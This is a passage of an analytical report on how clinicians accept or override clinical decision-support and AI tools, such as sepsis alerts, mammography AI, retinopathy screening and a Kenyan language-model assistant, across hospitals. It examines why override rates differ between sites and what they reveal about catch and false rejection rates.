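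The London study shows that override rates can vary within the same wards on the same day. Observers watched 18 clinicians on three cardiac wards and recorded 119 alerts, of which the clinicians overrode 77, or 65%. (The abstract gives 69% of 199, which does not match the study's own table.) Clinicians overrode 80% of alerts during ward rounds and 51% at other times. For the blood-clot reminder, they overrode 14 of 15 alerts during rounds and 6 of 19 at other times. In interviews, the doctors said they had no time for the assessment during the round and did it in the afternoon. Many of the overrides during rounds therefore only postponed the task. An audit that covered only ward rounds would make this hospital look much worse than one that covered the whole day.

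The widest contrast is between Seoul and Riyadh. In the Korean emergency department, doctors overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95.2% of 4.45 million alerts. About 80% of the Saudi alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and many were plainly useless. For example, prescribing a 9 mg dose of warfarin as tablets of different strengths could set off several duplicate alerts. Duplicates alone don't explain the gap in override rates, because it appears in every type of alert that both studies report.

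| Type of alert | Overridden in the Seoul emergency department | Overridden in the two Riyadh hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 64.4% | 94.7% |
| Dose | 65.3% | 97.8% |
| Drug interaction | 66.2% | 97.3% |
| Drug allergy | 51.9% | 91.3% |

Alert volume may partly explain the difference. Doctors in Seoul received about 14 alerts per 100 medication orders, while those in Riyadh received more than 300 per 100 inpatient orders. But doctors in Riyadh were also prompted to choose a reason for each override, whereas those in Seoul could carry on typing. The Saudi figures also cover every inpatient and outpatient department. Alsaidan and colleagues pooled data from the two hospitals, so the study cannot show whether staff at one responded differently from staff at the other.

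The Saudi data also show that a high share of appropriate overrides offers little reassurance. Two clinical pharmacists assessed 37 overridden duplicate-drug alerts and judged 32 of the overrides (86%) appropriate. If that share held for all 3.36 million overrides of this type, doctors wrongly rejected about 450,000 alerts, compared with the 187,000 they accepted. Even if every acceptance was right, they would have rejected about 71% of the duplicate-drug alerts they should have followed. This is a rough estimate because the sample was only 37, and the true figure could be nearer half, which would still be a very high false rejection rate.

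### The "cloud of context"

Yoo and colleagues noted that their override rate was lower than most American rates and offered two explanations. One is that their software does not interrupt the doctor. The other is what earlier work in health informatics called the "cloud of context": workflow, patients, resources, existing infrastructure, and the education and experience of staff and patients all affect how doctors respond to a decision-support system. If they are right, an override rate describes a tool in a particular setting, and there is no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere.

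In the Korean data, override rates varied with the severity of patients' illness and their symptoms or injuries. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. They overrode 86% for patients with cuts and 49% for those with nausea or vomiting. A department that treated more minor injuries would have a higher override rate, even with the same doctors and software.

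*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined painkiller alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain drugs. Clinicians overrode 4% of these alerts in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. The published counts show that they overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and about 4% for patients who had not. Rheumatologists probably see many more patients who already take these drugs, so the gap between the two specialties may largely be due to differences between their patients.

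The cloud of context is weak as an explanation because it is compatible with any result. It lists factors that might matter, but not how much each one does. The medication studies cannot supply this information because each describes one organisation, or a few, with its own software, rules, patients, staff and definition of an override. When all of these change together, comparing the studies cannot show which one caused a difference in override rates. Yoo and colleagues had no group of doctors using a more interruptive version of their system, so they could not test even their own two explanations against each other.

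Replication would help, but it is rare. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* cites a literature survey on clinical decision support in which only 3 in 1,000 papers were replication studies, and half of those could not reproduce the original result.

The infusion pump data come closest to comparing hospitals that use the same tool. Souza and colleagues, who work for the manufacturer, applied the same definitions to one pump platform at 90 institutions. The mean override rate was 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. For soft-limit alerts alone, the mean was 92.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Rates varied far more between the studies in the 2020 review, which suggests that much of the variation in that review came from differences in software and counting methods.

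There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, a rate so close to 100% has little room to vary. Clinicians acted on 3.6% of alerts on average, but they acted on about 2% at institutions one standard deviation below the mean and about 5% at those one standard deviation above it, which is a large relative difference. Second, each institution set its own dose limits, and the number of alerts per 100 infusions varied much more than the override rate did. The aggregate data also do not show which overrides were right.

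### How the mix of staff changes the rate

Two otherwise identical hospitals can have different override rates because different people review the AI's answers. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI that diagnoses ear disease from endoscope images. Three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents at a hospital in Seoul each diagnosed 100 images without help. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images again with the AI's answers. The AI got the main diagnosis right on 95 images and wrong on five.

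When their original diagnosis differed from the AI's, professors in the study rejected the AI's answer 34% of the time, senior residents 16% and junior residents 20%. The professors' rejections were right 42% of the time, the senior residents' 47% and the junior residents' only 17%.

These figures can be used to estimate what would happen at two hypothetical hospitals that use this AI. Professors read 80% of the images at one hospital and 20% at the other, and junior residents read the rest. Each reader is assumed to behave like the average for their group in the study.

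| Per 1,000 images | Mostly professors | Mostly junior residents |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between reader and AI | 297 | 428 |
| Conflicts in which the reader rejected the AI's answer | 89 | 94 |
| Override rate, as a share of conflicts | 30% | 22% |
| Override rate, as a share of all images | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Rejections that were right | 33 (37%) | 20 (21%) |
| AI errors caught, of 50 | at least 33 (65%) | at least 20 (40%) |

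The hospital staffed mainly by professors would catch at least 65% of the AI's errors, compared with at least 40% at the other hospital. These catch rates are minimums because the published counts don't show every case in which a reader departed from a wrong answer. The override rate is eight percentage points higher at the hospital with more professors when measured as a share of conflicts. It is slightly lower there when measured as a share of all images, because junior residents disagreed with the AI almost twice as often, so the second measure would make oversight at the two hospitals look about the same.

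The estimates rest on five wrong images and 13 readers, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The study's design also makes "rejection" hard to define. In 33 cases, a reader originally agreed with a correct AI answer but gave a wrong one three months later. Yi and colleagues attributed this to ordinary inconsistency and did not count it as rejecting the AI, but a hospital that logged only final diagnoses would have counted these cases as rejections.

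Mammography readers in Singapore showed a similar pattern by seniority. The counts in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* imply that when a reader and the AI disagreed, consultants were right in 45% of cases, senior residents in 37% and junior residents in 33%. A consultant's disagreement is therefore better evidence of an AI error than a resident's.

The effect of seniority on override rates also varies. Professors had a higher rate than junior residents in the ear study, but in the Korean emergency department, residents overrode 64% of medication alerts and faculty 56%. A hospital cannot apply a correction for seniority from one tool to another, so it has to report the rates separately for each group of reviewers.

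Acceptance rates also vary by specialty. Ophthalmologists accepted MedGuard's suggestions on 97% of the prescriptions it flagged, psychiatrists on 25% and rheumatologists on none. Liu and colleagues attribute several of the low rates to the tool's suggestions. For example, rheumatologists prescribe omeprazole to protect the stomach from steroids, but the tool flagged it as a sign of an unrecorded ulcer or reflux disease. Infectious disease doctors accepted 35%, partly because Taiwanese rules already require them to justify the stronger antibiotics on a separate system. In a country without those rules, the same alerts might be more useful and doctors might accept more of them.

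### The missing comparison for learned tools

No published study appears to compare override rates for the same version of one AI tool at several hospitals using the same counting rule, which would be the most useful evidence. Few studies report overrides of AI. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies and found override rates in only four, ranging from 12% to 38%. Those rates are lower than any in the 2020 review of medication alerts, but four studies of different tools are too few to show that clinicians accept AI more readily.

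There are several studies of MedGuard, but they tested different versions and differed on whether they counted acknowledging an alert as accepting it. MedAware, another learned system that looks for prescribing errors, has been studied in Israel and Boston. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes the Israeli work as comparing how often the new and old alerts led doctors to change a prescription, and the Boston work as checking whether the alerts were valid, so the two results are not interchangeable.

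Other studies cover several sites but measure something other than override rates. *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model* tested a Taiwanese model for prescribing errors on records from two American hospitals, which shows how the model performs there but not how American doctors would respond to it. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* surveyed nurses at nine Shanghai emergency departments that use the same AI to help decide which patients are most urgent. It asked whether the nurses intended to use the system, but did not measure how often they rejected its advice. Large screening projects may be the best place to look next. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 119 radiologists at 12 German sites, but the AI could be updated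 during the project, so a comparison by site would have to account for the version in use.

Researchers can estimate catch rates from ordinary practice when someone later establishes the right answer. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI services that look for bleeding in the brain with the final reports of radiologists who had seen the AI's results. The AI raised 293 false alarms and missed 45 bleeds, while the radiologists raised four false alarms and missed 12 bleeds. The radiologists must therefore have rejected at least 289 of the AI's false alarms (99%) and corrected at least 33 of its misses (73%). They were evidently much better at dismissing false alarms than at finding bleeds the AI had missed, a difference that a single override rate would not have shown.

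### When two sites' rates can be compared

Override rates at two hospitals can be compared only if both use the same version of the tool with the same threshold, and count partial acceptance, non-response, repeats and final decisions in the same way. The share of wrong outputs also has to be similar, and a difference in prevalence alone can make it differ. If reviewers differ in seniority or specialty, the hospitals should compare rates among reviewers with similar seniority and the same specialty.

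Comparisons between hospitals should also use the same stage of use, because override rates can change over time. Doctors' acceptance of MedGuard's alerts fell from 72% to 51% of flagged prescriptions within a year, while the number of doctors using it grew from 17 to 44. By contrast, the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study rejected fewer of the AI's positive findings over time. Different groups may also change at different speeds. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* describes a Korean hospital where override rates rose more among trainees and fellows than among faculty over 18 months.

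If all these conditions hold, a difference between two override rates is worth investigating, because either the catch rate or the false rejection rate must differ. Equal rates are still uninformative, as with sites A and B. To tell these sites apart, a hospital would have to check a sample of the outputs reviewers accepted as well as those they rejected. Of the 760 outputs accepted at each site, 5% were wrong at site A and 16% at site B.

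## Who reviews the output, when, and what they can do about it

Two hospitals can run the same AI at the same threshold but send its output to different people, such as a ward nurse, a physician, or a remote team. These reviewers differ in how much time they have and what they are allowed to do, so every oversight protocol depends on assumptions about staffing. Sepsis warnings, mammograms and retinal photographs reach their reviewers by different routes, and each route depends on something a new site may lack.

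### TREWS at five hospitals

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) succeeded TREWScore, which the Utrecht team examined. Johns Hopkins introduced it at five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, D.C. area, one at a time, between April 2018 and May 2019. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers its use until March 2020.

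When a patient's score passes the threshold, an icon appears in the electronic record, without a pop-up or a page. A physician, or another clinician with similar powers, can click the icon to see what led to the alert and then record whether the patient has sepsis. A nurse may look first and pass the alert on.

This design assumes that people who can order antibiotics look at the record often, as emergency clinicians do. When a patient had sepsis, emergency clinicians were 22% more likely than ward clinicians to answer an alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences, and about half as likely to dismiss it.

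TREWS raised alerts on 31,591 of the 469,419 hospital visits it screened. Clinicians answered 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they answered. Henry and colleagues call the 89% "adoption", meaning that a clinician recorded an opinion, whether or not they agreed with the AI. They also used the records to work out which patients had had sepsis, and their counts allow a fuller breakdown.

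| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| No answer recorded | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 |
| Total | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |

Clinicians who answered therefore rejected 75% of the false alerts (the catch rate) and 29% of the correct ones (the false rejection rate). Few studies of clinical AI in daily use provide enough data to calculate both. Neither figure is exact, because experts disagree about how to identify sepsis from records, and some patients may have developed sepsis only after a clinician correctly answered "no". As a stricter test, Henry and colleagues looked separately at patients with sepsis who went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics, usually four days or more. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of 2,463 alerts on these patients, which is again 29%.

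A further 1,772 patients with sepsis never triggered an alert.

The staggered launch introduced the same protocol at five hospitals and could have shown whether reviewers did equally well at each. But the main results pool all five, and Howard County General Hospital contributed 24 months of data while Sibley Memorial Hospital contributed 11. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) state in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that adoption stayed high at every site. That is encouraging, but staff can respond to nearly every alert and still dismiss ones they should have acted on.

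Johns Hopkins also adapted the arrangement to each hospital. It kept the same model but reset the threshold each time so that the model would have caught 80% of that hospital's past sepsis cases. While the alerts ran in the background, educators, including local clinicians, explained the tool and checked how it would fit the hospital's work. A small group then tried it before everyone else, and weekly emails reported how each unit was responding. As at Duke, the developers belonged to the same organisation and could help with every launch.

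At one of the community hospitals, TREWS raised an alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians wanted something they could verify at the bedside. They lost some warning time as a result.

Clinicians were also about 20% more likely to dismiss alerts on patients with sepsis in the evening and at night. Henry and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads made dismissal seem like the quicker option. A hospital with few staff at night could therefore have weaker oversight than Johns Hopkins during those hours, even if its daytime oversight is just as good.

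In a companion study, mortality among more than 6,800 patients with sepsis was 19% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022). Some of that difference may arise because the cases doctors recognise faster are more typical and easier to treat.

Bayesian Health, a company in which Johns Hopkins and one of the study's lead researchers hold shares, now sells the technology. Thirteen hospitals were using its software by September 2025, according to Cleveland Clinic (2025). MedCity News (2026) lists the University of Rochester and MemorialCare among the other users. The company announced in May 2026 that US regulators had cleared the device, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. A pilot at Fairview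 Hospital, one of the thirteen, covered more than 3,330 patients. The software produced a tenth as many false alerts as older tools and identified 46% more cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic to expand AI sepsis detection* (2025). These figures don't show how often Fairview's clinicians dismissed an alert, or whether they were right to.

### The Epic Sepsis Model and the 13% figure

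Writers on clinical AI often compare TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. That looks like a collapse of oversight compared with the 89% for TREWS.

The figure appears to come from Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut. Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner there, spoke at a webinar summarised in AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024). Epic's model issued more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of them. AgileMD sells eCART, the rival tool Yale adopted, so it had a reason to publicise the number.

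The two percentages probably measure different things. Henry and colleagues counted each hospital visit once, whereas the Yale total seems to include every alert, so repeated alerts for the same patient could make Yale's response look worse than it was. The workload also differed. Yale's total comes to about 460 alerts a day across the health system, while TREWS averaged about 13 a day at each hospital.

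The Epic model's alerts were also less useful to reviewers. An evaluation published in 2021 found that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all inpatients (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The model identified only 7% of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed. Epic replied that each health system needs to set its own thresholds for each type of user, which leaves the buyer to decide an important part of the protocol.

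Later work at the University of Michigan suggested that clinicians might ignore even a correct alert because they already suspect sepsis. Over a whole hospital stay, the model's AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.63 when the researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 0.53, close to chance, when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. (Mirugwe presents these figures as shares of patients identified, but they are AUROC values.) The team suspects that some of the model's inputs encode the clinicians' own suspicions (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). A nurse who leaves a correct alert unopened may be neglecting a patient or may already have started treatment, and the 13% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

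If the Epic sepsis model does pick up doctors' suspicion of sepsis from what they order, its usefulness will depend on local ordering habits. Its accuracy does vary between centres, and was lower at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, as University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes.

Most of this evidence concerns the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, and the multicentre study described earlier tested that replacement. Some hospitals kept the first version throughout 2023, so the date of the Yale figure doesn't show which version staff were ignoring.

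Mirugwe accepts that TREWS and the Epic model differ in their training data, what they predict, where hospitals used them and the support they received, but he thinks that designing TREWS with clinicians was a major reason for its success. That may be right, but no one has varied the design process while holding the rest constant. Yale provides a slightly tidier comparison because the health system stayed the same. After it switched to eCART, nurses completed a sepsis screen or a note of their level of concern for over 90% of patients with raised scores. However, Yale changed the model, the workflow and the monitoring of compliance together, and a completed form doesn't prove that the decision was good.

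Staff can also get a poor tool switched off if they can complain to someone with the power to stop it. In April 2020, a few weeks after the University of Michigan admitted its first patient with COVID-19, nurses there complained that the Epic model was alerting too often, and the hospital paused it. Researchers then checked alert volumes at 24 hospitals. EHRIntelligence reported that the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day had risen from 9% to 21% around the arrival of COVID-19. The reviewers' workload had changed suddenly even though the model had not moved to a new site.

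### Sending alerts to a central team

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, uses its Advance Alert Monitor to predict which patients are likely to deteriorate within about 12 hours, from sepsis or any other cause. The alerts go to nurses working remotely instead of to the ward. These nurses review each alert and the patient's chart. If they are concerned, they call a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and involves the doctor. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) studied the programme at 19 hospitals. Of the patients who reached the alert threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days where the programme was running, compared with 20.4% where it had not yet started. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme.

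This is the best evidence for central review, but it supports the whole package rather than central review alone, because the study had no group of hospitals where the same alerts went straight to bedside staff. It also didn't measure how many alerts the remote nurses wrongly held back.

Such a nurse changes how many correct and false alerts reach later reviewers. In an illustrative example, 250 of 1,000 alerts are correct, about the same share as for TREWS. The example assumes that the central nurse passes on 90% of the correct alerts and 40% of the false ones, and that physicians then confirm 71% of the correct alerts they receive and 25% of the false ones, as they did at Johns Hopkins.

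| Per 1,000 alerts | Physician alone | Central nurse, then physician |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts the physician must review | 1,000 | 525 |
| Correct alerts confirmed, of 250 | 178 | 160 |
| False alerts confirmed, of 750 | 188 | 75 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 90% |
| False rejection rate | 29% | 36% |

The nurse halves the physicians' work and prevents more than half of the false confirmations, but 18 more patients with sepsis go without a confirmed alert. Each reviewer added to a sequence can stop a correct alert. The real number could be smaller, because physicians might take an alert more seriously once a colleague has checked it.

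Central review is also expensive. At five minutes a chart, 460 alerts a day would take 38 hours, or nearly five eight-hour shifts. The nurses need access to every hospital's records and someone to call at each one at any hour. Henry and colleagues objected to the cost and argued that dedicated staff become harder to provide as a hospital adds tools for other conditions. They favour sending fewer, better alerts directly to the bedside. A single rural hospital can't spread the cost of a central team across many sites, as a large health system can.

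Ochsner Health, based in New Orleans, combined virtual nurses with the Epic model. In 2023 its index of sepsis deaths, which compares actual deaths with the number expected for such patients, fell by nearly 20% from the year before. The index improved at 23 of 28 sites, according to Ochsner's *Sepsis case study* (2024). The case study was an award application and had no comparison group, so the fall might have had other causes. It is still some evidence that Epic's model can work in some hospitals.

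A hospital can also remove the first reviewer. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues in which the AI called the rapid response team automatically. The hospital recorded fewer deaths and more calls to the team. Nobody could hold back a correct alert, but the team also had to attend the false ones, so this arrangement suits a hospital whose team has time to spare.

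A tool's buyer has to decide for itself who reviews the output and how they respond. STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025) describes how moving Duke's sepsis model to Summa Health meant rebuilding the live data feeds, deciding who should receive the alerts and agreeing on what that person should do about a red card.

### Two readers and a consensus meeting

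In sepsis care, an alert usually gets no further review once someone dismisses it. A suspicious finding is harder to dismiss in German breast screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus meeting. If they still consider it suspicious after the meeting, the programme recalls the woman for further tests.

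The PRAIM study, the 12-site German project mentioned earlier, added an AI to this system. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes two functions. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal before anyone read them, and it provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist read one of the most suspicious examinations and called it unsuspicious, a warning then marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist was prompted to accept or reject it. Radiologists therefore had to form an opinion before they saw the warning, which limits automation bias.

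At least one reader used the AI for 260,739 women. The warning appeared in 2,233 of these examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077 and rejected it in 1,156 (52%). After the consensus meetings, the programme recalled 541 of the women whose warnings had been accepted. Of those recalled, 204 had breast cancer, which was 12% of all cancers found in the AI group.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejections were right. If 2% of those women had cancer, radiologists rejected about 23 correct warnings, a false rejection rate of roughly 10%; if 5% had cancer, they rejected about 58, a rate of 22%. (Both estimates exclude any cancers among women whose warnings radiologists accepted but whom the meeting did not recall.) The PRAIM team planned to look for these cancers over two to three years of follow-up, both between screenings and at the next one.

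Radiologists also overruled the AI when it tagged examinations as normal. Of the 154,891 examinations it tagged this way in the AI group, 8,032 still went to a consensus meeting. The programme recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers that the AI had missed. The other 1,885 women did not receive a cancer diagnosis. The team estimated that if no one had read the examinations tagged normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, almost the same as the 17.6% achieved with full review, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. The screening programme has to decide whether finding 20 cancers justifies so many recalls, and another country might decide differently.

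The radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds on those without a tag and 99 seconds on those that triggered the safety net. Normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway, so the gap doesn't prove that the tag made anyone careless, but readers could see from the tag which mammograms they could read quickly.

Overall, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, so the team had to adjust for that choice. Some read the "normal" examinations with the AI and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because consensus meetings could not easily display notes made in two different programs. Radiologists at a site where everyone used one program might have used the AI quite differently.

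### Warnings that only the AI raises

PRAIM's safety net prompted one radiologist to reconsider. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD trial, the AI read every mammogram alongside two radiologists and could send a case to the consensus meeting by itself. The trial therefore shows how the meeting treated suspicions from different readers. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

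| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases discussed | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |

The meeting was three times as likely to recall a woman when a single radiologist had flagged her case as when the AI had. Yet the AI's flags led to 19 cancers being found and the radiologists' to nine, from almost equal numbers of cases. Part of the contrast in the last column is to be expected, because if the meeting recalls only the most convincing of the AI's cases, a larger share of the women recalled will have cancer. But that can't explain the difference in the number of cancers found. The meeting seems to have given too much weight to radiologists' flags,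 too little to the AI's, or both.

Part of the reason may be that the AI, unlike a colleague, cannot explain in the meeting why it flagged a case. The 1,800 AI-only cases that the meeting turned down may also include cancers that appeared later, but nobody has counted them, so the false rejection rate is unknown here too. The balance may well differ at other hospitals, because it depends on who attends the meeting and how much they defer to one another.

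The trial's main comparison was still favourable. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

### Where one radiologist reads alone

Many countries do not have two radiologists read each mammogram. Castelo Branco, Franco and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a review of 30 studies, that Brazil mainly uses single reading. They consider AI well suited to such places because it can act as the second reader, and they found the largest improvements among less experienced radiologists. They also warn that these radiologists are the most likely to follow the AI when it is wrong.

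If a single-reading site copied PRAIM's software, pressing "accept" would have a different effect. In Germany, accepting a warning sends the case to a meeting, which recalled 541 of the 1,077 women whose cases reached it this way. A radiologist working alone would recall every woman whose warning they accepted, so the same 1,077 acceptances would produce 1,077 recalls. To avoid the extra recalls, the radiologist would have to reject more warnings, without a colleague's help in deciding which ones.

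The second reader also protects against the AI's influence. For 59% of the women in PRAIM's AI group, one of the two readers used the AI and the other didn't see its results. Suppose the AI tags a cancer as normal, and a radiologist would miss that cancer 20% of the time without seeing the tag and 40% of the time after seeing it. If two readers both see the tag, they would both miss the cancer 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If only one sees it, they would both miss the cancer 8% of the time (0.4 × 0.2). These figures assume that the readers' mistakes are independent, but some cancers are hard for everyone to see, so the true benefit of a second reader would be smaller.

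The Swedish MASAI trial suggests that a programme can drop the second reader for some women without harm. Its AI sent most examinations to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In early results, this found 20% more cancers than standard double reading, while the recall rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, cover about 106,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screenings, including those readers had missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so single reading of low-risk examinations did not lead to more missed cancers. But a clinic with one radiologist can't give the riskiest examinations a second reader, as MASAI did, so the trial doesn't show that patients there would be equally safe.

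### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In eye screening, the person beside the patient may not be qualified to judge the image. Nurses at local clinics in Thailand photographed patients' eyes to check for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. They sent the photographs to an ophthalmologist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Google built an AI that could read the photographs while the patient waited. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed its use at 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019 (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020).

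In the first six months, the AI rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) as too poor to grade. Few clinics had a room that staff could darken properly, so many photographs came out dim or blurred. Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable photograph had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Nurses sometimes believed that the eye was healthy and the trip unnecessary, but they could not overrule the AI. They could only take another photograph while other patients queued. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study.

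Uploading an image also took 60 to 90 seconds at some clinics, and at one the internet connection failed for two hours during a screening session.

A test of the AI's accuracy on good photographs would not have revealed any of this. The protocol depended on a dark room, a fast connection and a specialist within reach, and many of the clinics lacked at least one. Google's team later changed the rule so that a specialist would review ungradable images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel, which returned the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

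The study is now mainly of historical interest because the system has since changed. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with retina specialists also reading the images. The AI detected 91% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists 85%, with almost identical specificity. In 2024 Google licensed the technology to companies in India and Thailand, with a goal of six million screenings over ten years.

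Good results in one programme may not carry over to another. Mirugwe cites an evaluation of a different retinopathy algorithm in public health settings in northern India. The algorithm's sensitivity fell from 87% in validation to 60% to 80% in these settings, and its specificity was as low as 14%, partly because routine cameras took poorer pictures. With a specificity of 14%, the AI would refer 86% of healthy patients. If one patient in ten had the disease, a specialist who was supposed to check only the AI's positive findings would see more than 80% of everyone screened.

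## How coaching and follow-up shape oversight: language models in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

Between 2024 and 2025, Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, changed how its AI delivered advice and then how managers followed up on it. The clinics and the records system stayed the same. Penda's experience shows how much oversight can change even when the AI doesn't move, and how much another organisation would have to rebuild if it bought the same software.

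Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinical officer's notes to a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), which writes comments on them. The clinical officer has to decide whether the comments are right. Oversight is harder to measure for written advice than for a flagged mammogram, because a clinician can follow one sentence and ignore the next.

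### A button that clinicians had to press

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. A clinical officer pressed a button in the patient's record and chose a type of feedback, such as a long "comprehensive" review, a one-paragraph summary or a treatment plan. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar, so an overconfident clinician could make a mistake in a seemingly easy case that the AI never reviewed.

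*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported that use also varied between clinics. In July 2024, clinicians used the button in 29.3% of consultations at the Zimmerman clinic and 53.7% at Kawangware, the lowest and highest rates in the network. By September, the rate was 80.6% at Kangemi and 40.7% at Umoja 2. The gap between clinics had grown from 24 percentage points to at least 40, even though they had the same employer, software and training.

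For the same safety study, a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from those three months, comparing the clinician's original notes, the AI's advice and the final notes. In 115 visits (7.8%) they considered some of the advice harmful, and in 37 of these the concern was serious. Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 visits, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48. They therefore caught the harmful advice in 42% of these visits if partial adoption counts as a miss, or 78% if it counts as a catch. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

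Clinicians often ignored helpful advice too. In 118 visits they used the AI's advice to remove or reduce a risk in their original notes, but in another 362 they left the risk in place despite helpful advice. By these figures, they followed about 25% of the helpful advice, compared with 58% of the harmful advice.

Much of this difference could come from clinicians leaving their plans unchanged, rather than from poor judgement of the AI's advice. They made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of the reviewed visits. Suppose a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, presses the button and changes nothing. If the AI endorsed the antibiotic, the clinician is counted as adopting harmful advice. If the AI objected to it, the clinician is counted as ignoring helpful advice. When Agweyu and colleagues looked again at the serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the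 AI endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes.

Some of the AI's mistakes came from missing local context. It read "FGC", which stood for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It sometimes recommended tests that the clinics did not have, and clinicians said this advice reduced their confidence in the tool.

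The safety study covered only the comprehensive reviews, which made up 15% of uses over the eight months. Clinicians may also have saved the button for harder cases. Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. At the physician panel's rate, they would have found about eight. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the two groups probably applied different standards. A new site that audited its own AI could get a reassuring result for the same reason.

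### Automatic warnings and thresholds written in words

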